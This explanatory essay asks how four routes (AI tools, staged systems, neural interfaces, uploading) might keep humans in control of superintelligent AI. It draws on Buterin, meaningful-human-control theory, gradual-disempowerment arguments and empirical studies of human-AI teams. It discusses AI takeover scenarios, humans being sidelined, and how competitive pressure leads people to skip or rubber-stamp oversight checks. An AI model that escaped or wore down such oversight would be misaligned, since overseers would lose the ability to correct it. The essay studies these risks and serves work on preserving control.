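# Four Routes to Keeping Humans in Control of Advanced AI: Better Tools, Staged Systems, Neural Interfaces and Uploading

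## What keeping humans in control means, and the four routes to it

Human control of an AI system means that people understand what the system is doing, set its goals, and can stop it or reverse its actions in time. Most software meets that standard easily, but it is harder to meet with systems that think faster and better than the people in charge of them. Some people who expect such systems hope to keep humans in control by linking them more closely with machines, and their proposals range from modest to very strange.

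The mildest route is to build AI as a better tool, which a person works with step by step. A staged system goes a little further by separating planning, judging and acting, with decision points between them where a person must choose, correct or refuse before the work continues. A neural interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, and would let people work with computers without using their hands and eyes. Uploading would put a particular person's mind on a computer. It depends on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the visible behaviour.

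"Tool" and "agent" describe how software runs, and the same AI model can serve as either. A tool acts only when a person directs it, one step at a time. An agent takes a goal and carries it out through many steps that nobody spelled out. A programmer who reads each suggested line of code before accepting it is using a tool. A programmer who types "fix this bug" and leaves until the change is finished is using an agent, and probably gets more done but knows less about how it was done.

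Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. It makes every part of the definition of control harder to meet. People who cannot follow an AI's plan cannot easily tell whether it serves the goal they set, so they may not know when to use an off switch.

### Keeping the comforts and losing the say

Humans could lose control without anyone dying. People might live on, perhaps very well, but no longer decide anything that matters. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The question combined the two outcomes, so it is unclear how many respondents had disempowerment without extinction in mind.

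Some people inside the AI industry seem resigned to humans losing control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he ranked it above the one he feared most, which was that everybody might die.

That is one anecdote, but the position now has a name, "handoverism", meaning a plan to let AI systems take charge. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it and that another researcher, Boaz Barak, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or badly unstable, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. If he is right, all four routes fail as ways of living with superintelligence,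 though the milder ones could still be useful in a world that held off building it.

### Buterin's argument for merging

The argument connecting the four routes comes from Vitalik Buterin, who is best known for creating Ethereum at 19 (Fortune, 2023). Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain with no central owner. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) replies to a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm but makes an exception for AI, because he regards it as a new type of mind that might overtake ours, unlike inventions such as the printing press and the telephone.

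Buterin asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent Minds take good care of humans. Buterin calls these humans pets, because the Minds run everything and the humans who appear to be doing something important are mostly carrying out tasks for the Minds.

*Star Trek* is more flattering to humans, who give the orders while very capable computers obey. Buterin doubts this arrangement could last. He argues that wherever there is competition, civilizations that give humans a smaller role would outperform those that insist on human command. The machines might also persuade humans to free them. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to guess how long it would take to persuade the child to sign a release. He more or less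 admits that this comparison is only an intuition. The competition argument is stronger, though it applies only where there are rivals willing to remove humans from command.

One common response to the danger is to put a single body in charge of the most advanced AI. Buterin discusses a proposed multinational consortium, and also the "pivotal act", in which one AI takes a single action that leaves humans in charge of a safer world. He thinks a successful consortium would naturally become a minimal world government, and that people do not trust any specific institution with such power. In nine small social-media polls, he asked whether respondents would prefer one group to monopolize advanced AI with a decade's head start or everyone to wait ten years. The majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. These polls are some evidence of how much the people who saw his posts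 trust a single group, but not of whether a single project would be safer.

Buterin's deeper objection is that a small group could use advanced AI to entrench itself in power forever. Rulers have always needed other people to watch the population and fight wars, and those people sometimes refuse. A regime with AI to interpret surveillance and robots to fight would need far fewer of them.

Buterin is also attracted to the idea of having many AIs, in many hands, each keeping the others in check. He doesn't trust it either, partly because of his own experience. Ethereum's community worked to stop any one program from dominating its network, and the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. He credits coordinated effort for that and doubts that a market would have done it unaided. Superintelligent AIs acting independently would be harder to balance, since the strongest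 might improve itself until nobody could restore the balance.

Naam (2026) takes the other side in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He sees no natural monopoly in frontier AI, and expects competing companies and models whose weights anyone can download to erode any leader's advantage. He says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement depends on that condition. Naam's case is strongest for AI systems that people and firms use to check one another's excesses, while Buterin is worried about systems that no longer answer to people. A stable balance among AIs also would not address Buterin's other complaint, because humans could be pets of many AIs as easily as of one.

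### From Photoshop to uploading

After rejecting both arrangements, Buterin considers AI that enhances human thinking instead of replacing it. His first example is drawing software. The prominent image generators of 2023 took one instruction from a person and did the rest. He would prefer AI versions of Photoshop, where either the artist or the AI makes a rough draft and the two improve it together with real-time feedback. He also mentions the similar Open Agency Architecture, which divides an AI system into stages, with people making decisions between them.

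He calls this mundane, something almost everyone could support, but thinks it will not be enough. This is because, unless a world government can find and stop every small group with a few processors, somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, perhaps one that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and people using tools with their hands will not keep up. At that speed, a one-minute human check would delay the machine by the equivalent of almost seventeen hours of its own thinking, so a competitor would be strongly tempted to skip the check.

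This step depends on two assumptions: that nobody can prevent superintelligence for long without a frighteningly powerful state, and that slower, supervised systems would have no adequate defence against faster, unsupervised ones. Someone who rejects either assumption can stop at better tools and staged systems, and has no reason to pursue neural interfaces or uploading, at least for the sake of control.

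Buterin accepts both and also looks to neural interfaces, which he expects would shorten the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to find facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Biological improvements to the brain might follow. Further in the future, the two lines of work could join in uploading, which he also likes because keeping backups would protect a person from physical harm.

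He concedes that these steps may be irreversible, that the powerful could gain most from them, and that a device able to read and write to minds is itself dangerous, so he wants an open-source movement to lead the work on neural interfaces. But he replies that independent superintelligence would make all of these problems worse. He also argues, on political grounds, that telling AI developers to stop gives them nothing to do, whereas a programme of building human-enhancing technology gives them work and possibly profits.

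Buterin says that human feedback at each step of a decision reduces the temptation to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so lowers the chance that it does something nobody wanted. That benefit is easiest to see in the Photoshop-like tools, which he expects to be outcompeted. It is much less clear that neural interfaces would preserve it. Even if an interface carries signals in milliseconds, the person using it still needs longer to deliberate, and they lose control if they accept suggestions faster than they can weigh them. Uploading might eventually speed up the person's own thinking, but it would keep them in control only if the upload is still the same person.

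### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea is much older than current concern about AI. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". People would set the goals, "at least in the early years", form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs, though he was the only subject and acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. He distinguished symbiosis from systems where the remaining operators mainly do what engineers have failed to automate, which also describes some of what is now called "human oversight". He did not expect the partnership to last, conceding that machines would dominate thinking in the distant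 future. He guessed that it would be useful for perhaps 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, treated the individual and their tools, concepts and methods as one system to improve. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions, so better understanding counted as well as more output. Engelbart also observed that people affect the world through limited motor channels and learn about it through limited sensory ones. Neural interfaces attempt to widen or bypass those channels. Both men wanted people to think better, whereas Buterin wants people to think well enough to stay in charge.

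### Where Buterin stands in 2026

Buterin phrased the heading of this part of his 2023 essay as a question, "A happy path: merge with the AIs?", and he has not become more certain since. In July 2026, according to RT's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), he wrote that he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, and that humanity still had no fully satisfactory plan for a transition to superintelligence. He proposed that the opposing camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as severe economic crises or large-scale security threats. He had already shown some openness to delay in 2023, when he wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might prove more popular than licensing.

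Buterin's distrust of concentrated power has held steady. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, written in November with what he calls medium confidence, Buterin (2026) attacks the plan in which safety-minded companies race to build the most dangerous AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. His alternative, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), combines public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. The summary doesn't mention neural interfaces or uploading, but it is short, so this is only weak evidence that he has become less enthusiastic about them. In an interview earlier in the year, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discussed topics closer to the tool end of the range, including the risk of relying too much on automated systems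 and the value of continuing to learn and think for oneself.

Time may be the larger problem for his path. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #194* that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario included a 2027 intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thought people had overreacted to the latest evidence and advised readers to also prepare for a mostly normal 2029. If the shorter timelines are right, anything that requires new brain science would arrive too late unless someone slowed AI down first.

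### What "more radical" means

One route is more radical than another if it changes more of the human being and is harder to undo. A tool changes how someone works, and they can close the program. A staged system is about as radical as a tool, since it mostly moves a person's attention from every step to chosen decision points. Either can still be hard to reverse for an organization that has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work, but that changes the organization rather than anyone's body or mind.

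Neural interfaces vary widely on the scale. A headset can be taken off, while an implant requires surgery to insert and remove, and a device that writes to the brain affects the person more directly than one that only reads from it. Uploading is at the far end because it replaces the mind's entire biological basis, and no known procedure would return an upload to a living brain. The scale measures how much a route changes the person, not how much control it provides, so a very radical route could give people less control than a well-made tool.

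## How to test whether a route keeps humans in control

Six tests can show whether a route keeps humans in control. Most come from splitting the definition of human control into its parts, and the last comes from Buterin's worry about concentrated power.

1. The person understands the choice.
2. The person sets the goal.
3. The person can stop the system.
4. The person acts fast enough to matter.
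5. The person can undo the step.
6. The person does not depend on one owner of the technology.

Each test needs a sign of failure that an outside observer could see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where policymakers widely accepted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to provide one. It starts from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" and still have little control. For example, an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on lacks both the information and the options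 to influence much.

They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system's good record is therefore weak evidence of control until someone has tested it in different circumstances.

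The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and realizes that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one person meets both requirements.

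Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore to blame. The theory also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. A self-driving car should probably put traffic laws before its owner's whims, but a brain implant that tracked its manufacturer's reasons over the wearer's would be alarming. Both conditions are also rather abstract. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats them as high-level design requirements that engineers still have to turn into properties of actual systems.

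### Losing control without a takeover

Tracking and tracing are easiest to apply to one system at a time. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if each AI system followed its instructions.

Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that these institutions need people. Firms need workers, whose wages return as spending, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work instead, much of the pressure to treat people well goes away. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

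Humans can lose control without anyone planning it, because the competition that Buterin describes among civilizations also leads companies to gradually reduce human oversight. People could still be prosperous, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. For example, taxing AI profits to support everyone would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

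Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account is technologically deterministic. He argues that its feedback only makes matters worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects organized resistance and conflict to change the course of events. That seems a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. It is a weaker criticism of the underlying mechanism, because people need to notice a loss before they can resist it, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people might notice late. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, for example, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised.

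Anyone judging a route should apply the tests at more than one level. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, insist on specifying who is in control of what, because one person or group can have control while another has lost it. For example, a programmer may fully control a coding tool while their company could not survive a week without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win by being more efficient while their work drifts away from what people value, the drift will spread even though every team includes a human.

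### What failure looks like

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists understanding, or "epistemic access", as one condition for effective oversight. The overseer needs to know enough about the risk and which action would reduce it, but not everything about the system. A route fails this test if the overseer cannot say, before a step runs, what it will do and what would make them refuse it. An observer can also plant some bad steps and count how many the overseer approves, or measure how long each approval takes. Someone who approves a ten-page plan in three seconds has not read it, and human checks often become a formality in this way.

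A tester can check whether a person sets the goal by changing the goal and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes with it. This tests the tracking condition, and it should cover the larger goal behind the task as well as the immediate instruction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields correctly but fails to serve the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

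It is harder to notice when the system has changed what the person wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) distinguishes people who keep their goals but lose the power to act on them from people who can still act but whose goals have changed. Its mathematical model covers the loss of power and leaves changes in goals for future work. One partial remedy is to have people write down their goals before they start and compare them with their goals later. People also change their minds for good reasons, so a difference is only a reason to ask questions. I expect this problem to be most serious with devices that write to the brain.

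The stop test requires a drill. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. Under the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a human overseer of a high-risk system should be able to use a stop button or similar procedure. A working button is not enough if the job is so dull that the overseer's mind wanders, or if the consequences of stopping are so serious that nobody dares to do it. The signs of failure are a system that keeps running after the stop command and an organization that refuses to hold the drill.

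How quickly a person needs to respond depends on how quickly harm develops. Time stamps can show whether the person had time to notice the damage and respond before it was complete. If not, the person was not in control at that moment. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a human guarantees little when a system runs at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

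Sometimes control exercised earlier can make up for this. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems, and pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, responsibility then depends on whether the pilot, and the engineers and inspectors he relies on, checked beforehand that the cockpit would let him do his duty. Similarly, Baum and colleagues recommend that, before an agent starts, people set its rules, its limits and the conditions under which it should call a human, and that they later inspect the results and revise the rules. This works only as well as people can foresee the situations the agent will meet.

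Slowness is less dangerous when a step can be undone, because people can still correct a mistake late. The drill is to restore the earlier state, and it fails if the backup doesn't work or the staff who knew the old procedure have left. Some steps, such as sending a message, can't really be undone. The question of whether a step can be undone also applies to the route as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they have lost their influence and no realistic means of restoring it remains. The word "realistic" matters because a legal right to reclaim a decision is of little use to people who no longer know how to make it.

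A system could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still leave its users dependent on a single owner. A route fails in this way if one company or government can change the price, the terms or the system's behaviour, and users have nowhere else to go. An observer can test for this by timing a move to another supplier. Replacing a writing assistant might take an afternoon, while replacing an implant would mean surgery, and an upload would depend on whoever ran its hardware for its continued existence. Having many owners also carries a risk, because competition among them helps push companies to drop human checks.

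### A task with 100 steps

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the demands for speed and understanding conflict. A task has 100 steps, and the machine needs 1 second for each. A human check takes 30 seconds: 25 to understand the step and 5 to respond. The machine waits during each check.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 × 1 | 100 |
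| A person checks every step | 100 × (1 + 30) | 3,100 |
| A person checks one step in twenty | (100 × 1) + (5 × 30) | 250 |
| A person checks every step, with an interface that makes the response instant | 100 × (1 + 25) | 2,600 |
| An upload running 1,000 times faster checks every step | 100 × (1 + 0.03) | 103 |

The instant response saves only 16% of the time, because most of each check is spent thinking. A higher bit rate, which lets the person send more information each second, would shorten the 5 seconds spent responding but not the 25 spent thinking. Checking fewer steps saves far more time and needs no new technology.

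If the machine becomes 1,000 times faster, the fully checked task takes 3,000.1 seconds instead of 3,100, a saving of about 3%. Without checks, it takes 0.1 seconds. With full checking, the task used to take 31 times as long as it did without checks, and now it takes about 30,000 times as long. The faster machine therefore barely helps people who check everything, but it greatly increases the incentive to skip the checks. Buterin and Kulveit et al. both worry about this competitive pressure.

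The upload's advantage also depends on the machine's speed. With the faster machine, an upload checking every step would finish in 3.1 seconds, again 31 times slower than with no checking. The upload would have to keep getting faster as the machines did. Everyone who had not uploaded would be as slow as before, and Kulveit and colleagues cite Robin Hanson's description of an economy of uploads that moves too fast for other people to compete in.

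An interface that made the response instant and also halved the 25 seconds needed to understand each step would bring the fully checked task to 1,350 seconds. To match the 250 seconds the task takes when a person checks only one step in twenty, the interface would have to cut understanding to 1.5 seconds per step, about a seventeenth of the original time.

### What the example assumes

The example's most important assumption is that the checker understands each step. If 25 seconds is too short, or the step is beyond the person's understanding, checking every step adds 3,000 seconds and provides no control. An upload running 1,000 times faster could fit almost seven hours of thought into 25 seconds. That would help with steps that only need more time, but it might not help with a plan that the same person could not follow in a year.

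The figure of 250 seconds also assumes that the 95 unchecked steps are harmless. If one of the 100 steps is dangerous and the person checks five at random, there is a 95% chance that they won't check the dangerous one. Harm can also build up from steps that look fine individually. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Reviewing each item would defeat the agent's purpose, but reviewing only the general pattern would be too coarse to protect the researcher's commitments, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

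It would be better to choose the decision points by what could go wrong. If only five steps could do lasting damage, and people knew which five, checking those would take the same 250 seconds and give much more control. But somebody would have to identify those steps in advance, which requires understanding the whole task. Leaving the choice to the machine would mean trusting it about when it needs supervision.

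The example also leaves out refusals, which would add time for repairs. It doesn't account for fatigue either, though checking every step takes 50 minutes of a person's attention and the hundredth check may be less careful than the first.

The assumption that the machine waits matters less than it seems. If the machine worked ahead while one person checked, the task would still take 3,001 seconds, and the machine would complete 30 more steps before the person finished checking the first. Ten people sharing the checks could finish in about 310 seconds, far quicker than one person with an instant-response interface. This works only if they can judge the steps separately and undo whatever the machine did in the meantime.

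## AI tools that a person works with step by step

An AI tool can work out what to do and let a person do it. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes an example from Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written about AI risk. Google Maps scores several routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another.

Buterin still favours tools of this kind. In August 2025, he argued that systems allowing more human input give safer and better results, and he asked for models with strong editing functions (Akolkar, *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*). When a developer described building an autonomous agent in February 2026, Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum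 Updates*, 2026).

### Building a tool for shared revision

Such a tool works in short cycles. Either the person or the AI makes a draft, the other changes something, and the person checks the result before the work continues. The longer the cycle, the more work one misunderstanding can spoil. If the AI misreads an instruction and changes one paragraph, the writer loses a minute, but if it rewrites forty pages, the writer has to search for the resulting errors and may not bother.

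The person also needs to see what changed. Word processors already mark insertions and deletions, and programmers use a "diff", a display of the lines that differ between two versions. Pictures are harder because a model can alter any part of the image while redrawing one corner. The tool could outline each altered region and let the artist flip between the old and new versions. Unrequested changes are the most important to mark, because the person won't be looking for them.

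The tool should store each of the AI's changes separately, so that someone who notices a bad change from ten minutes ago can remove it and keep everything since. An undo button that only steps backwards in time would also remove the later work. If later changes depend on the bad one, the tool should show which of them would also have to be removed.

Offering several options helps because people tend to accept a single answer. The options have to differ in ways the person cares about. Because the AI chooses the options, the person should always be able to reject them all and start from their own draft. Choosing between them also takes work. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*) thinks product designers should use AI to make quick prototypes, but he isn't sure how to prove which of three prototypes is best.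 He expects old-fashioned usability testing to help.

Some designers also want to let people steer the AI in the middle of a cycle. A contributor to the website Civic AI hopes for software that makes it easy to keep redirecting the AI as it works. That would suit a long drawing or document, but a person who is steering continuously has less time to think about where the work is going.

### One poster, two tools

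Suppose a volunteer needs a poster for a river clean-up. With a prompt-and-accept tool, she types one sentence describing the event, looks at the picture and uses it. With a shared-revision tool, she starts from a rough sketch of the river with the town's old bridge on the left. The AI offers three styles and fills in the one she picks. She makes the people in the picture older, because most of her volunteers are retired. She then removes a rowing boat the AI added and moves the date to where people will see it.

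| Choice | Prompt-and-accept tool | Shared-revision tool |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the poster | Person | Person |
| Layout and the old bridge | AI | Person |
| Drawing style | AI | AI offered three, person picked one |
| Age of the volunteers | AI | AI drafted, person changed it |
| Rowing boat | AI | AI added it, person removed it |
| Light and colours | AI | AI |
| Position of the date | AI | Person |
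| Using the finished poster | Person | Person |

The volunteer made two of the eight choices with the first tool. With the second, she made four herself and had the final say on three more. She left the light and colours to the AI both times, but she gave up little control by doing so if she saw them and didn't mind.

She could have asked for the bridge and the retired volunteers in a longer first prompt, but only if she had thought of them in advance. People often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. She may not have realized that the volunteers' ages mattered until the AI drew a group of students. So a draft that she can easily change helps her set the goal as well as reach it.

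The second poster also took longer. If the volunteer needs fifty posters by Friday, she will probably accept whatever the AI draws first, even if the tool lets her revise it. The tool's designer can check for this by recording how often people change or reject a suggestion.

### When people and AI do better together

The evidence is mixed on whether people and AI get better results by working together. If they always did, nobody would have a reason to remove the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Of the 5,126 papers in the initial search, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 measured effects.

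They compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread in the scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, someone who cared only about the score should have used the better performer alone.

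The average combines cases with very different results. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design and interface for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

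Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. That is a hypothesis, but it fits the results. A company that removes the person from the bird task loses 17 percentage points of accuracy, but it gains 4 by removing the person from the hotel review task. As AI improves, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews, and companies will have more reason to remove people, which is a problem for human control.

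Creative work looked more promising. When people chose from a fixed set of answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they made something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. The second figure came from only 34 effects and could easily be zero, since its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that making a picture takes an idea, which a person may supply best, and a lot of routine filling in. The volunteer and the AI divided the work on the poster in roughly this way.

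Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so the same team repeated the analysis for generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found nearly the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second result depends on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The shortfall is larger than the 2024 figure, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so the comparison does not establish that newer AI makes partnership harder.

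AI agents did nearly all the work of this second review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The review's findings agree with those of the 2024 review, which is reassuring because people did the 2024 review by hand and the two share almost no studies.

The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only 3 of the experiments in the 2024 review had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show whether it helps. The newer finding is a correlation, and teams that divide work well may differ in other ways, but designers could still try dividing tasks like this. In most of the older experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to use it, which is close to prompt-and-accept.

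None of these experiments measured human control. A person who lowers average accuracy from 73% to 69% might still catch a rare mistake that would seriously harm someone, and Vaccaro and colleagues say this could justify keeping a human involved in cases such as medical scans and bail decisions. The person might also be involved because the decision is theirs to make. But a funder who wants human control over tasks that AI does better should expect worse performance.

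### Feeling faster

People are also poor judges of how much a tool is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with an AI chat and an agent. Cursor lets a programmer accept changes or return to an earlier checkpoint.

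The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting the AI's output, which accounts for some of the lost time. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues also link the slowdown to the programmers' familiarity with their projects, which left less for the AI to add, and to unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

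The rejected suggestions are encouraging for human control, because people in the trial understood the work well enough to refuse more than half of what the AI offered. The gap between how fast they thought they were working and their measured speed is more worrying. A person who can't tell whether a tool is saving time may also misjudge whether they are still doing the thinking. The trial didn't test that, but it does show that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a tool is helping.

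The slowdown may already be out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning group and 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include no change. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, notes that METR calls these estimates very weak evidence about the size of any improvement.

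The experiment ran into trouble because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI saves the most time, METR thinks the true benefit is larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates speedups from 5% to 25% under different assumptions and doesn't offer any of them as a best guess.

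People may find it hard to go back to working without AI tools, even though closing the program is as easy as ever. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A year or so of better tools made some experienced people unwilling to work without AI for $50 an hour, even on half their tasks.

### Losing the skill to check

Being unable to do a task without AI matters more than being unwilling to, because a person who has forgotten how to do it will find it hard to judge the AI's work or to carry on when the AI fails. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI draws a box around anything on the screen that looks like a polyp, a growth that may turn into cancer. It is purely a tool, since the doctor moves the camera and decides what to remove.

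Budzyń and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using such software for some of their procedures. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, when working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

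That is a relative fall of about a fifth in something that affects whether patients get cancer. But the study was a simple before-and-after comparison with only three months on each side, and doctors were not randomly assigned to use the software. The patients in the second period may have been healthier, or something else may have changed with the season or in the clinics.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. The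 experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients where necessary.

This trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the periods in the same order, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. A few of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last period, and one did only 14. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often at the end and three found them more often.

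Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm to the Polish doctors' skill may have been temporary. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for the software to show a box might search less carefully for a while when it is off.

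The Polish situation is the relevant one for planning for an AI failure, since a failure would affect people who were still using the tool. The Norwegian result is better evidence about whether a hospital could give up the tool and recover. If the Polish decline is real, it also suggests that occasional practice is not enough to protect doctors' skills, because these doctors averaged 34 unassisted procedures each during the three months in which their results got worse.

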